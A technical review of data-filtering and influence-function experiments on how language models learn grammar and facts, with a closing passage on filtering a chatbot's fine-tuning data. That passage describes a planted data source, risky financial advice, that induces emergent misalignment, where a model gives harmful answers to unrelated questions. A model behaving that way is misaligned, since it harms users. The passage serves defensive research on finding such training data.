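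The reflexive pairs have a related difficulty. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits "himself" into two and keeps every other reflexive as one. The single token for "herself" never occurs in the filtered corpus, so training pushes its probability towards zero, while the two pieces of "himself" may well still occur elsewhere. A network trained on this corpus could therefore favour "himself" whatever the subject was, and its score would depend on how often "himself" happened to be right. This would account for a score as low as 30.5 percent. Ignorance of the rule doesn't explain that score, since a network that merely guessed would be near 50. Sindlinger and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but a breakdown of the errors by pronoun would be enough to check it.

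The choice of test items can reverse the sign of filtering's measured effect. In some of BLiMP's NPI pairs, the NPI appears only in the bad sentence, as in "Many skateboards also roll" against "Many skateboards ever roll." A network that has never read "ever" gives the bad sentence a very low probability and gets the pair right without knowing anything about NPIs. On BLiMP's 7,000 NPI pairs, filtering raised accuracy by 12.4 points at 68 million tokens and by 15.7 at 130 million. Sindlinger and colleagues noticed the problem and replaced these with 100 pairs built from naturally occurring sentences in a newer dataset, on which the same filter lowered the same networks' accuracy by 16 and 15 points. Other studies that remove a word altogether and then test on BLiMP may overstate what the network can do without it.

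### Evidence that got past the filters

Accuracy on "there" sentences held up after filtering when the corpus was large. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the filter missed some of these sentences and that the pattern is easy to learn anyway. In their hand check of 100 candidate sentences, the filter caught 78 percent of the real cases. The size of the corpora supports their explanation. The smaller corpora are random samples of the large one, so the 5.6-billion-token corpus has about 83 times as many "there" sentences as the 68-million-token corpus. If 22 percent of them survived filtering, the filtered network at 5.6 billion tokens was still trained on about 18 times as many as the full network at 68 million. The filtered network scored 91.3 percent and the full network 91.7 percent.

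The same arithmetic works for wh-islands, where the filter caught only 62 percent of wh-questions. The 38 percent that remained in the large corpus are about as many as 2.1 billion tokens of unfiltered text would contain. The filtered network scored 44.5 percent, between the networks trained on 1.3 billion (39.3 percent) and 5.6 billion (58.7 percent) tokens of unfiltered text. Its score looks like that of a network trained on a smaller unfiltered corpus with about as many wh-questions.

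These comparisons are rough. The 5.6-billion-token networks also had 356 million weights, against 125 million for the smaller ones. Many of the surviving sentences had missing spaces, which made the grammatical analysis fail, and a network may learn less from such garbled text. But a filter with fixed recall leaves more evidence behind as the corpus grows, so its effect can shrink with scale even if the network needs direct evidence just as much. Dai and colleagues use influence scores to target the evidence that filters miss.

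The wh-island filter was also imprecise, since 38 percent of the sentences it removed weren't examples of the construction. These mistaken removals took out a small, random-looking portion of question-like text, and Sindlinger and colleagues didn't train a network with matched random removal to measure their effect.

### Facts that survive the removal of their sentences

In the same study, Sindlinger and colleagues ran a second experiment, on facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". They tested the network on BEAR, a set of 7,731 relations between two entities, in which it has to pick the right entity from a list of candidates. They counted a fact as learned only if the network ranked the right answer first in all three phrasings of the question.

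They tested only facts whose two entities appear together in at least 10 sentences of the corpus. That left 601 facts for the general corpus of 5.6 billion tokens and 3,221 for a Wikipedia corpus of 4.8 billion. For each of these facts that the full network had learned, they deleted the sentences naming both entities. They also deleted sentences naming just one of them, unless that entity had 30,000 mentions or more. Deleting every mention of France, for example, would have changed the whole corpus. The filters removed 0.6 percent of the sentences in the general corpus and 1.2 percent in Wikipedia.

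| Corpus | Full network | Filtered network | Facts lost | Facts gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 5.6B tokens | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Wikipedia, 4.8B tokens | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

The drops of 3.7 and 3.2 points are much smaller than the 25 points for reflexives, partly because the full networks got few facts right to begin with. The full Wikipedia network got 659 of the 3,221 facts right, and its filtered counterpart missed 261 of those, or 40 percent. The filtered network also got 158 facts right that the full network had missed, which made the net drop smaller.

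Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to interference between facts. With mentions of Warsaw deleted, "Warsaw" no longer competes with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some gains may also be noise, because the filtered network was trained on its data in a different order. Even two networks trained on identical data would each learn some facts that the other didn't, in about equal numbers on average. If all 158 gains are noise, then about 158 of the losses are too, and filtering removed roughly 103 facts, or 16 percent of those learned from the full corpus. If none of the gains or losses are noise, filtering removed 40 percent. Training another network on the full corpus with a different seed would have narrowed this range.

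The 398 facts that the Wikipedia network kept are more surprising. For rare entities, the filter had deleted every sentence it could match, so the network must often have answered from something else. It may have guessed a person's birthplace from the form of the name, or favoured answers that are common in the corpus. Influence scores support this: among the ten training sentences with the highest scores for each Wikipedia fact, only 19 percent named both entities, and 66 percent named just one. The full network probably guessed some of its correct answers too, and deleting sentences about a fact doesn't prevent such guesses. Replacing a fact with a false one would separate guessing from learning, since no network would guess the false answer.

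The scoring rule matters here as well. With per-token scores, filtering lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia facts by only 0.8 points, and on the general corpus it raised accuracy from 7.4 to 8.9 percent. With summed scores and a smaller budget of 1.3 billion tokens, accuracy dropped by 9.1 points on the 309 facts that this corpus supported. So the claim that removing facts lowers accuracy by "3 to 4 points" holds for one scoring rule at one scale, and shouldn't be compared directly with the grammar results.

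### Inserting invented words instead of removing real ones

Filtering always risks missing some of the text it is meant to remove. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, avoided this by adding new words to 16 million words of Wikipedia. Each new word was an artificial tag that the tokenizer treated as one token and that appeared nowhere else, so they could control exactly how often the network saw it. Their BabyBERTa networks, small models that learn by filling in hidden words, saw a tag between 0 and 100 times.

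Oba and colleagues compared three kinds of training sentence. In a test of whether the network prefers "[new word] has devoted herself" to the same sentence with "himself", the first kind was the "herself" sentence itself. The second had the same structure but different words, such as "[new word] is painting herself". The third had a different form but still indicated the gender, such as "[new word] judges her work". They repeated this for seven phenomena, including subject-verb agreement and whether a verb takes an object.

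The networks generally learned from the exact sentences. From sentences with the same structure but different words, they learned slowly in about half of the phenomena and not at all in the others. They mostly learned nothing from sentences with a different structure, even after 100 exposures. For verbs that take an object, accuracy fell as the network read more of these sentences, which were of the type "every lion hunts what no prey can [new verb]". The object comes earlier in such sentences and the verb stands at the end, so the network probably learned that nothing follows this verb.

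This result and that of Patil and colleagues involve different kinds of learning, although the first is often set against the second as a negative result. The networks of Oba and colleagues were trained on Wikipedia text with ordinary reflexives, pronouns and verbs, so they could learn the rule that a reflexive agrees with its antecedent. They also had to learn a fact about one new word, such as its gender, which only sentences with that word could supply. In a filtering experiment, the words are mostly familiar and the network has to learn the rule.

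Oba and colleagues also define "direct evidence" more narrowly than filtering studies do. They count only the test sentence itself as direct, and sentences with the same structure but different words as indirect. Misra and Mahowald, or Sindlinger and colleagues, would remove those sentences as examples of the phenomenon. By the filtering studies' definition, the networks of Oba and colleagues failed to learn half of the phenomena from direct evidence. Their success with exact sentences may only show that a network remembers a sentence it has read 100 times.

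The form of the invented words also had a large effect. With the bare tag and no exposure, networks scored 47 percent on whether "this" or "these" goes with the noun, which is about chance. When Oba and colleagues added a plural "s" to the plural tags, still with no exposure, the score rose to 80.5. With pronounceable made-up words cut into ordinary word pieces, it was around 90. English marks its plurals, so a child meeting an invented plural would hear the "s", but the bare tag removes that clue. Oba and colleagues chose the tag so they could count exposures exactly, and they describe the choice as a trade-off between control and realism.

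Insertion has other drawbacks. At 100 exposures for each of the 200 test templates, a single phenomenon requires 20,000 inserted sentences, all short and written by GPT-4, which is about 3 percent of the 675,000 sentences in the corpus. Also, 50 percent isn't always the right baseline, because networks with no exposure to the new verbs scored 90 percent on the pairs that test whether a verb takes an object. Oba and colleagues measured seed variance only for networks with zero exposures, where the standard deviation between three seeds was 1 to 3 points for most phenomena and 5 for one form of subject-verb agreement, so small differences along the learning curves may be noise.

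### Putting the direct evidence back

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* introduces PoSH-Bench, a training corpus and test for grammatical rules that some linguists think children can't learn from what they hear. The text is 10, 30 or 50 million words of child-directed speech, subtitles and simple written English. The researchers made one corpus by filtering out the direct evidence for the rules, then made a second by putting direct evidence back at its natural rate while keeping the number of sentences equal. The second corpus acts as a matched random removal control, so comparing the two gives roughly the specific effect of removing the direct evidence.

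They count much less as direct evidence than Sindlinger and colleagues do. For reflexives, they removed only sentences in which the reflexive has more than one candidate antecedent, such as "The boy said the girl likes herself," which make up 0.067 percent of the corpus. They kept sentences like "The girl hurt herself." For yes/no questions, they removed only the sentences that show which auxiliary verb moves to the front, about 0.2 percent. The transformer results below are averages over three seeds.

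| Accuracy without → with direct evidence (%) | 10M words | 30M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 52.8 → 53.4 | 57.6 → 57.3 | 65.1 → 62.1 |
| Yes/no questions | 55.7 → 55.0 | 54.7 → 53.3 | 53.8 → 54.1 |

Direct evidence had no detectable effect in these runs. But in most of these cells the networks had hardly learned the rule, and a score of 55 percent cannot fall much when the evidence is removed. The only real test is reflexives at 50 million words, where the filtered networks scored 3 points higher, with standard deviations of 2 and 3 points between seeds.

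One of the two other phenomena in PoSH-Bench is the contraction "wanna" (as in "When do you wanna laugh?"), for which the researchers found no direct evidence even before filtering. Yet after filtering, transformers scored 9 to 13 points higher on it and LSTMs scored 4 to 9 points lower. The standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was as high as 19 points, so three seeds are too few to distinguish these differences from noise.

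The researchers' statistical analysis makes the differences look more certain than they are. For each type of network, it treats 148,500 answers as separate data points, but these come from 33 networks, each tested on 4,500 pairs, and answers from the same network are correlated. The analysis allows for some seeds doing better or worse overall, but not for one network happening to do badly on "wanna" on one corpus. Its interval for the effect of filtering on "wanna" in LSTMs, −0.49 to −0.32 in log-odds, is therefore too narrow. Averaging each network's answers into one score and comparing the scores would give a wider, more accurate interval.

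### Where the designs differ

| | Patil and colleagues | Sindlinger and colleagues | PoSH-Bench | Oba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Wikipedia | Openly licensed text, largely patents | Speech and simple writing | Wikipedia |
| Size | 83M words | 68M to 5.6B tokens | 10M to 50M words | 16M words |
| Change | Remove particular constructions | Remove all listed words, or a whole construction | Remove only the sentences that settle the rule | Insert invented words |
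| Test | BLiMP | BLiMP and 100 natural NPI pairs | 4,500 new pairs | 4,200 new pairs |

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest at the corpus sizes where they overlap. Sindlinger and colleagues' two smallest corpora are about the size of Patil and colleagues' Wikipedia corpus. On reflexives at that scale, with summed scores, filtering moved accuracy by less than 4 points in either direction, and in PoSH-Bench by 3 points or less. The small-scale effects on NPIs and "there" are larger, but the NPI result depends on the scoring rule. The very large drops begin at 1.3 billion tokens, a size at which nobody else has filtered grammatical phenomena.

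The amount of training text may explain the disagreement. If so, a network trained on little text relies on rough cues spread over many sentences, and it learns the reflexive rule from reflexive sentences only when trained on much more. Removing those sentences would then take away a skill that the network trained on little text never had. Sindlinger and colleagues' influence scores give some support to the opposite view. At 5.6 billion training tokens, reflexive sentences made up 30 percent of the ten most influential sentences, a smaller share than at small training budgets. Most of the rest were related sentences such as "The boy hurt his knee." This is consistent with a network that learns a more general rule from more text, and such a rule should survive filtering better.

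Filter breadth seems a more likely cause. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the words themselves from the training data, so the network had to choose between words it had never read. Neither Patil and colleagues' filter for modified subjects nor the PoSH-Bench filter for reflexives does this. A score far below 50 percent suggests that the network is systematically biased towards one form, not merely that it lacks the rule. A broader filter also changes what the experiment tests, from whether a network extends a rule to new cases to whether it can use a word it has never seen.

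Sindlinger and colleagues trained one network per condition and say they couldn't afford more. The full and filtered networks share initial weights but not data order, and nobody knows how much two full networks would differ. Reflexive accuracy after filtering was 30.5 percent at 1.3 billion tokens and 49.9 percent at 5.6 billion, while the full networks scored 74.7 and 75.0 percent. The 19-point difference between the filtered networks could come from the additional training data, the larger network or the seed. PoSH-Bench uses three seeds per condition, which is better but still too few for a phenomenon as unstable as "wanna".

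Sindlinger and colleagues didn't replace the sentences they deleted. They chose phenomena whose removal would leave the corpus mostly undisturbed, so the shorter corpus can hardly explain a drop of 25 or 44 points. It could explain part of a 3-point drop, and the fact experiment's conclusion rests on drops that small. That experiment lacks a control that randomly removes sentences about other entities with similar numbers of mentions.

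PoSH-Bench and Oba et al. divide by sentence length when scoring test sentences, but Sindlinger et al. don't in their main results. This difference matters most for negative polarity items (NPIs).

### One experiment that would decide it

A narrow filter on a large corpus remains untested. Reflexives would suit this experiment best because both Sindlinger and colleagues and PoSH-Bench studied them. The corpus would have 1.3 billion tokens, which is enough for a full network to reach 75 percent and is the size at which the broad filter did the most damage.

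An experimenter would train networks on four versions of a corpus: the full corpus, one without any sentence containing a reflexive, one without the sentences in which a reflexive has competing antecedents, and one without a random set of sentences that matches all the reflexive sentences in number and length. She would add other text to the three altered versions to restore the token budget. Five seeds per version would give 20 networks, and networks with the same seed would share their initial weights. The test pairs would compare reflexives with equal numbers of tokens, such as "herself" and "themselves", so that summed and per-token scores agree.

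If networks trained with the narrow filter stay near 75 percent accuracy while those trained with the broad filter fall to chance, then Patil and colleagues and Sindlinger and colleagues were both right, but they answered different questions. Networks would be able to extend a rule from simple sentences to harder ones, but not to use pronouns they have never read. If the narrow filter also brings accuracy down to chance, then networks at this scale would depend on the few sentences that show which rule is correct, and the good results on small corpora would have come from tests the networks could pass without the rule. The first outcome seems more likely, because much of the damage at 1.3 billion tokens looks like the result of missing vocabulary.

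## Finding and removing the evidence a filter leaves behind

Patil and colleagues' networks passed tests on constructions missing from their training data, but the experiment couldn't identify which sentences had helped. Dai and colleagues used trained networks to find them. They estimated how much each of 2.4 million training sentences supported a network's grammatical preferences, set aside those that matched Patil and colleagues' filters, and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest. Networks retrained without those sentences did worse on every phenomenon.

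This is good evidence that the scores pick out sentences that matter. It is harder to tell whether those sentences are a different kind of evidence or partly the direct evidence that the filters missed.

### How an influence score ranks a sentence

The ranking needs a number $f$ that measures how well a network does on a phenomenon and changes smoothly with the weights. Accuracy won't do, because a tiny change in the weights usually flips no minimal pair at all. Dai and colleagues instead take each pair's margin $m$ and compute

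$$\ell_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

This loss is near zero when the network strongly favours the acceptable sentence and large when it favours the other one. Its gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, which is about 0.05 for a margin of 3, 0.5 for a margin of 0 and 0.95 for a margin of −3. $f$ is the average loss over the pairs, so the scores mostly reflect pairs that the network gets wrong or barely gets right.

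Now suppose a researcher gives training sentence $i$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and lets training settle again. Before the change, the weights were at the bottom of the loss, where the slope is zero. The extra weight tilts the loss by $\epsilon g_i$, and the weights move until the curvature cancels the tilt, so $H\,\Delta\theta = -\epsilon g_i$. Solving for the movement and multiplying by $q$, the gradient of $f$, gives

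$$\Delta\theta = -\epsilon H^{-1} g_i, \qquad \Delta f \approx -\epsilon\, q^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

Leaving the sentence out means setting $\epsilon = -1/N$, which gives the formula in the first section. A positive score means the loss on the minimal pairs would rise without the sentence, so the sentence helps. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ as the resistance of the other training points. If moving a weight would raise the loss on many other sentences, one sentence can't move it far.

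A model with a single weight illustrates the formula. Let the training data be 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let the loss on each number $z$ be $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The best weight is the mean, 4, and the curvature is 1. The gradient for the 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the formula predicts that leaving it out changes the weight by $-6/4 = -1.5$. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2. The predicted change has the right direction but is too small, because removing a quarter of the data isn't a tiny change.

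Dai and colleagues' network has 67 million weights, so $H$ would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries and take up 18 petabytes at four bytes each. They approximate it with EK-FAC, which Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied to language models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. Within a layer, a weight's gradient is its input multiplied by an error signal at its output. If the two are statistically independent, the block splits into two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the error signals. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, that replaces about 350 billion entries with about 1.2 million. EK-FAC then corrects the amount of curvature in each direction. A small added constant, called damping, keeps the inverse of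 $H$ from becoming very large where the loss is nearly flat.

The scores cover less than half of the network's weights, because Dai and colleagues computed gradients only for the attention and feed-forward layers. They left out the word vectors, which account for 38 million of the 67 million weights. A network probably stores some information about "themselves", such as the fact that it is plural, in that word's vector. Sentences that affect the network mainly by changing its word vectors may therefore score too low.

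The last step is to divide each score by the size of the sentence's own effect on the network. With $B$ for the approximate inverse Hessian, the score becomes

$$r_i = \frac{q^\top B g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^\top B g_i}}$$

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) introduced this correction because outliers and mislabelled examples tend to dominate raw influence scores. In one of its image experiments, the top five training images for each of 10,000 test images included only 4,869 different images, and the correction raised that to about 26,000. Like a cosine similarity, the corrected score depends on the direction in which a sentence pushes the weights but not on how hard it pushes, so the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences are not quite the 60,000 whose removal should do the most damage. Normalising can also favour short fragments. Sindlinger and colleagues normalise in a similar way, and 22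 percent of the top-ranked sentences in their Wikipedia fact experiment had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

### Why the score doesn't predict retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence scores with actual retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression and poorly for neural networks. Most of the gap came from three differences between the calculation and a real retraining run:

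- The calculation adjusts a finished network, while retraining starts from random weights and may end up at a different minimum.
- Damping holds the weights close to their old values, and nothing does this in retraining.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so part of what retraining changes is just the effect of more training.

Errors from the linear approximation and the approximate matrix inverse were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues found that the scores instead closely track how the finished network would respond to losing one example if its other predictions had to stay about the same.

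To predict the effect of removing many sentences at once, here 60,000, the standard method adds up their individual scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that this misses interactions, such as redundancy between sentences that teach the same thing. A simpler version of this error occurs in the one-weight model, where removing 3 and 10 together lowers the mean by 2.5 but their scores predict a drop of only 1.25. The method is better at ranking groups by their effect than at predicting the size of the effect. In experiments on datasets small enough for repeated retraining, *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between the predicted and actual effects of removing groups, although the predictions were usually too small.

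Dai and colleagues need only the ranking, which they test by retraining. This test would not work for single sentences, because the effect of leaving out one example depends heavily on the seed.

### The groups they removed

Dai and colleagues trained five reference networks, with different initial weights but the same data order, on an 80 percent sample of Patil and colleagues' Wikipedia corpus. For each of 15 phenomena, they randomly split the BLiMP pairs into a query set, which defines $f$, and a held-out set used only for testing. They ranked the sentences separately for each reference network and removed 60,000, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They then trained a new network with the reference's initial weights and data order, and tested it after the same number of passes over the data.

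They compared this with removing three other groups of the same size.

**Matched random sentences.** For each influential sentence, this control uses one picked at random from the 10 unused sentences of the same length with the closest average word frequency. None of these matched the filter. The influential sentences differ for each reference network, so the control has five random draws.

Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 non-matching sentences with the highest BM25 scores against the vocabulary of the query pairs. BM25 is a standard search-engine score that is higher when a document shares words with a query, especially rare words. Removing these sentences tests whether influence scores merely find sentences that use the same words as the test.

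**Direct evidence.** They removed 60,000 randomly chosen sentences that matched the filter. Only five phenomena had that many.

In total, they trained 270 networks on altered data.

### What happened to accuracy

In all five networks, removing the influential sentences lowered held-out accuracy on all 15 phenomena more than removing the matched random ones did. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. The table gives average percentage accuracy for eight phenomena, with an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence for each.

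| Test pair | Full corpus | Random removed | Influential removed | Extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dress crumples" / "The dresses crumples" | 92.6 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 3.2 |
| "There aren't many lights darkening" / "There aren't all lights darkening" | 96.4 | 96.8 | 92.4 | 4.4 |
| "Carl cures those horses" / "Carl cures that horses" | 94.1 | 94.2 | 85.6 | 8.6 |
| "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer" / "…suffers" | 73.6 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 12.3 |
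| "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" / "…herself" | 59.1 | 62.1 | 33.6 | 28.6 |
| "Should I ever join?" / "I should ever join." | 31.0 | 33.0 | 3.7 | 29.3 |
| "Only Bill would ever complain" / "Even Bill would ever complain" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" / "It's herself who criticized Karen" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 44.4 |

Random removal had almost no effect. Across the 15 phenomena, the networks in that control scored on average 0.2 points higher than the reference networks. Removing the BM25 sentences also had little effect, except on the "Should I ever join?" pairs, where accuracy fell by 8 points. So the influential sentences matter for some reason other than shared vocabulary. This is a little surprising for such a small network, because Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential text for an 810-million-weight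 model mostly shared words with the query, while for a 52-billion-weight model it was related by theme.

The comparison with direct evidence is less informative. For all five phenomena, removing 60,000 direct examples did less harm than removing the influential sentences. Dai and colleagues suggest that direct evidence may not need to be highly influential. But they chose the direct examples at random and the influential sentences for their high scores, so the two groups differ in how they were selected as well as in the kind of evidence. Removing the 60,000 most influential direct examples would be a fairer comparison. The direct-evidence runs also left between 13 and 87 percent of the direct evidence in the corpus.

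Dai and colleagues also tested each retrained network on the other 14 phenomena. Influential sentences might just be clean, varied sentences that help a network with everything, in which case removing them would hurt all 15 phenomena. Matched random removal can't rule this out, but testing on the other phenomena can. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's lowered it by a median of 0.3. The damage spread mostly to closely related phenomena, averaging 2.2 points within a BLiMP category and 0.4 across categories. For pairs of phenomena like those illustrated by "those horses" and "those lucky horses", removing the influential sentences for one lowered the score on the other by about 8 points.

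### Five pairs and a p-value of 1/32

To test significance, Dai and colleagues computed the extra loss on held-out pairs for each reference network, averaged over the 15 phenomena. That gives five differences, all positive. They then used a sign-flip test, a kind of exact paired test that Leuchs and Neuhäuser, in *A SAS/IML algorithm for exact nonparametric paired tests*, describe step by step. If it made no difference which group a network lost, each of the five differences would be as likely to be negative as positive. Five differences can have $2^5 = 32$ combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as large as the observed one. When all five are positive, only the observed combination qualifies, so

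$$p = \frac{1}{32} \approx 0.031$$

The test is one-sided, and with five pairs its p-value cannot fall below 1/32, however large the differences are. A two-sided test would also count the combination with all five signs reversed and give 2/32, or 0.0625, which misses the usual 5 percent threshold. A sixth reference network would have lowered the two-sided minimum to 0.031. Testing the 15 phenomena separately, with a standard correction for 15 tests, would require at least nine networks to reach significance even with one-sided tests, so it makes sense that Dai and colleagues averaged over the phenomena first.

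The size of the drops is better evidence than the p-value. Passives gave the noisiest result relative to its size, an extra drop of 5.8 points with a standard deviation of 2.7 between networks. The t-statistic is about 4.8, and 2.8 is enough for significance at the 5 percent level if the differences are normally distributed.

All 75 results are positive, but they are not independent, because they share five sets of initial weights, one order of the data, one corpus and one architecture. The result should hold for other initial weights, but there is no direct evidence about other corpora or larger networks. The test items are also fixed. A method like the multi-bootstrap could account for the choice of items as well as seeds, but not for the choice of corpus.

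### The biggest drops

The largest drops came mostly from phenomena that the reference networks had barely learned. Dai and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.78 between a reference network's accuracy and the extra drop, and conclude that weakly learned phenomena depend on a small set of sentences or on fragile surface patterns. Part of the correlation may arise because the same reduction in margins lowers accuracy more when the average margin is near zero than when it is well above zero. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and removing some sentences lowers every margin by 1. If the average margin was 0, accuracy falls from 50 to 16 percent. If it was 2, accuracy falls from 98 to 84 percent.

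Like the below-chance reflexive scores after the broad filter, the very low scores point to a bias. On "It's herself who Karen criticized" the retrained networks scored 6.3 percent, so they must have consistently preferred "It's herself who criticized Karen," perhaps because "who" is often followed directly by a verb. The removed sentences may have suppressed that preference without teaching anything about reflexives. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for weakly learned phenomena the removal may just shift preferences tied to BLiMP's sentence templates.

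I would therefore put more weight on the seven phenomena where the reference networks scored above 85 percent. The median extra drop for these is 7.7 points, smaller than the headline 12 but still larger than the noise. The "only" sentences are unusual because the networks had apparently learned them well, scoring 82 percent, and then fell to 42 percent.

Dai and colleagues chose sentences by their effect on the query pairs and reported results on the held-out pairs, so they did not test on the same items they used for selection. But both sets come from the same templates and vocabulary, so a sentence that supports a template's wording helps on both. BLiMP has more than one template for nine of the 15 phenomena, and for those they could have ranked sentences with one template and tested on another.

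### Leaks or different evidence

Some sentences counted as "indirect evidence" are direct examples of the construction being tested. Patil and colleagues designed three of their filters to remove a construction only when it contained words from the BLiMP test. The determiner-noun filter lets through "It is not positioned to compete with those products" because "products" isn't on its word list, though the sentence is as good an example of "those" with a plural noun as any in the test. "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" counts as indirect evidence for reflexives because the filter only targets subjects with a relative clause. Sindlinger and colleagues would have removed that sentence as direct evidence.

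Other leaks would come from parsing mistakes. Dai and colleagues didn't check a sample by hand, but they expect little leakage because Patil and colleagues preferred filters that removed too much. But a missed example is the same kind of training data as a caught one, so influence scores should be good at finding it. For the "there" sentences, the filter matched 90 percent of the 100 most influential sentences and 15 percent of the top 60,000, compared with 1.2 percent of the whole corpus. Roughly 31 percent of all the matching sentences were therefore in the top 60,000. If the filter had missed one "there" sentence in ten, about 3,200 would still be in the corpus, and about 1,000 of them would be among the 60,000 that Dai and colleagues removed as indirect evidence.

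Dai and colleagues' main evidence about what the sentences contain is structural coverage, the fraction of a filter's grammatical conditions that a sentence meets. For the 11 phenomena where this measure can vary, the influential sentences scored higher than the matched random ones, by a median factor of 4.7. Leaks would also raise the score, because a leak such as "those products" meets every structural condition and fails only the word list. A more useful test would be to sort the influential sentences into those that show the rule with other words and those that don't show it at all, and retrain without each group. Reading 200 sentences per phenomenon would also help, although even a sample with no leaks would be compatible with a leak rate of up to about 1.5 percent, or 900 sentences.

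The experiment also leaves the direct evidence in the corpus. Networks trained without the influential sentences got worse even though they could still read every sentence that matched the filter, so the direct examples were not enough to make up for the loss. But this doesn't show how networks learn a construction when the direct examples are missing, as they were in Patil and colleagues' experiment. The scores come from networks that had read the direct evidence, and a network without it might rely on different sentences. To find out, Dai and colleagues would have to filter the corpus, train new reference networks on what is left, rank the sentences again, and then retrain without the highest-scoring ones.

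## Filtering fine-tuning data that does no better than random removal

Dai and colleagues lowered a small network's grammar scores by removing 2.5 percent of its training sentences. Rosser and Lee tried something similar on a chatbot's behaviour, in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They removed up to a quarter of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, the prompts paired with good answers that developers train a model on after pretraining. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random.

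### The OLMo experiment

Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open language model with 7 billion weights, starting from its "mid-train" checkpoint. After pretraining, this checkpoint had been trained on another 100 billion tokens, mostly maths, code, instruction-following and reasoning. They used 25,000 fine-tuning examples, a 1 percent sample of OLMo's published fine-tuning set with the same mix of categories. To save money, they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. The rank, here 64, sets the size of those matrices.

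They chose seven behaviours that the fine-tuned model showed more than the mid-train did:

- bold text and other formatting
- "on the one hand, on the other hand" framing
- references to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- liberal-leaning political answers
- answers that favour the Chinese government's positions
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

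Each behaviour had 100 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers against a rubric.

Rosser and Lee used four methods to rank all 25,000 examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour. A model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each example from −5 to 5. A probe, a simple classifier trained on synthetic answers that did or didn't show the behaviour, scored the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). An activation method checked whether fine-tuning had shifted the activations on an example in the same direction as it had on questions that bring out the behaviour. The fourth method was EK-FAC, the influence function that Dai and colleagues used.

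For each method, they removed the top-ranked 10 percent of examples, retrained from the mid-train checkpoint and compared the result with that of removing a random 10 percent. They repeated this with 25 percent. The random control matches the number of examples but not their length, so a method that favours long answers also removes more text than the control.

### What filtering changed

No method clearly beat random removal on most behaviours, and some did worse. The most surprising case was the phrase "your feelings are valid". Removing 2,500 examples did not make the model say it any less, even though only about 0.2 percent of the examples, roughly 50, pair "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern". For both-sides framing, Rosser and Lee also removed data in steps, guided by the judge. The behaviour declined as they removed more data, but just as fast as when they removed examples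 at random.

They even tried editing the data, by deleting every pair of asterisks that marks bold text. The retrained model used bold just as often.

Refusal was the exception, because filtering with the probe or the judge reduced it. Consistent with this, a model fine-tuned only on coding problems refused no more than the mid-train, although it picked up the other behaviours to some degree. When Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked 25 percent of refusal examples to the coding data, refusal came back. Together, the removal and addition results are stronger evidence of the examples' effect on refusal than either result alone.

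The probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the retrained model scored like the mid-train model on every other behaviour too. The fine-tuning run had apparently failed to produce an assistant at all.

### A planted behaviour with a known source

A filter may fail because no small set of examples causes the behaviour, or because the ranking methods are bad at finding that set. To check the methods, Rosser and Lee ran a positive control, a test on a case where the right answer is known. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the risky advice causes emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to finance. Each method then removed 6,000 of the 12,000 examples.

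| Removal method | Finance examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 of 12,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 2,981 of 6,000 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 of 6,000 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 1,942 of 6,000 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 of 6,000 | 2.65% |
| Model judge | 163 of 6,000 | 0.00% |
| Known source labels | 0 of 6,000 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe clearly work here. EK-FAC's advantage over random removal is 1.8 points, but with about 800 answers per model, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points before counting seed variance. The activation method left more finance examples in the data than EK-FAC did but halved the misalignment rate. It may have found the more harmful examples, or the difference may be due to chance variation between the two runs.

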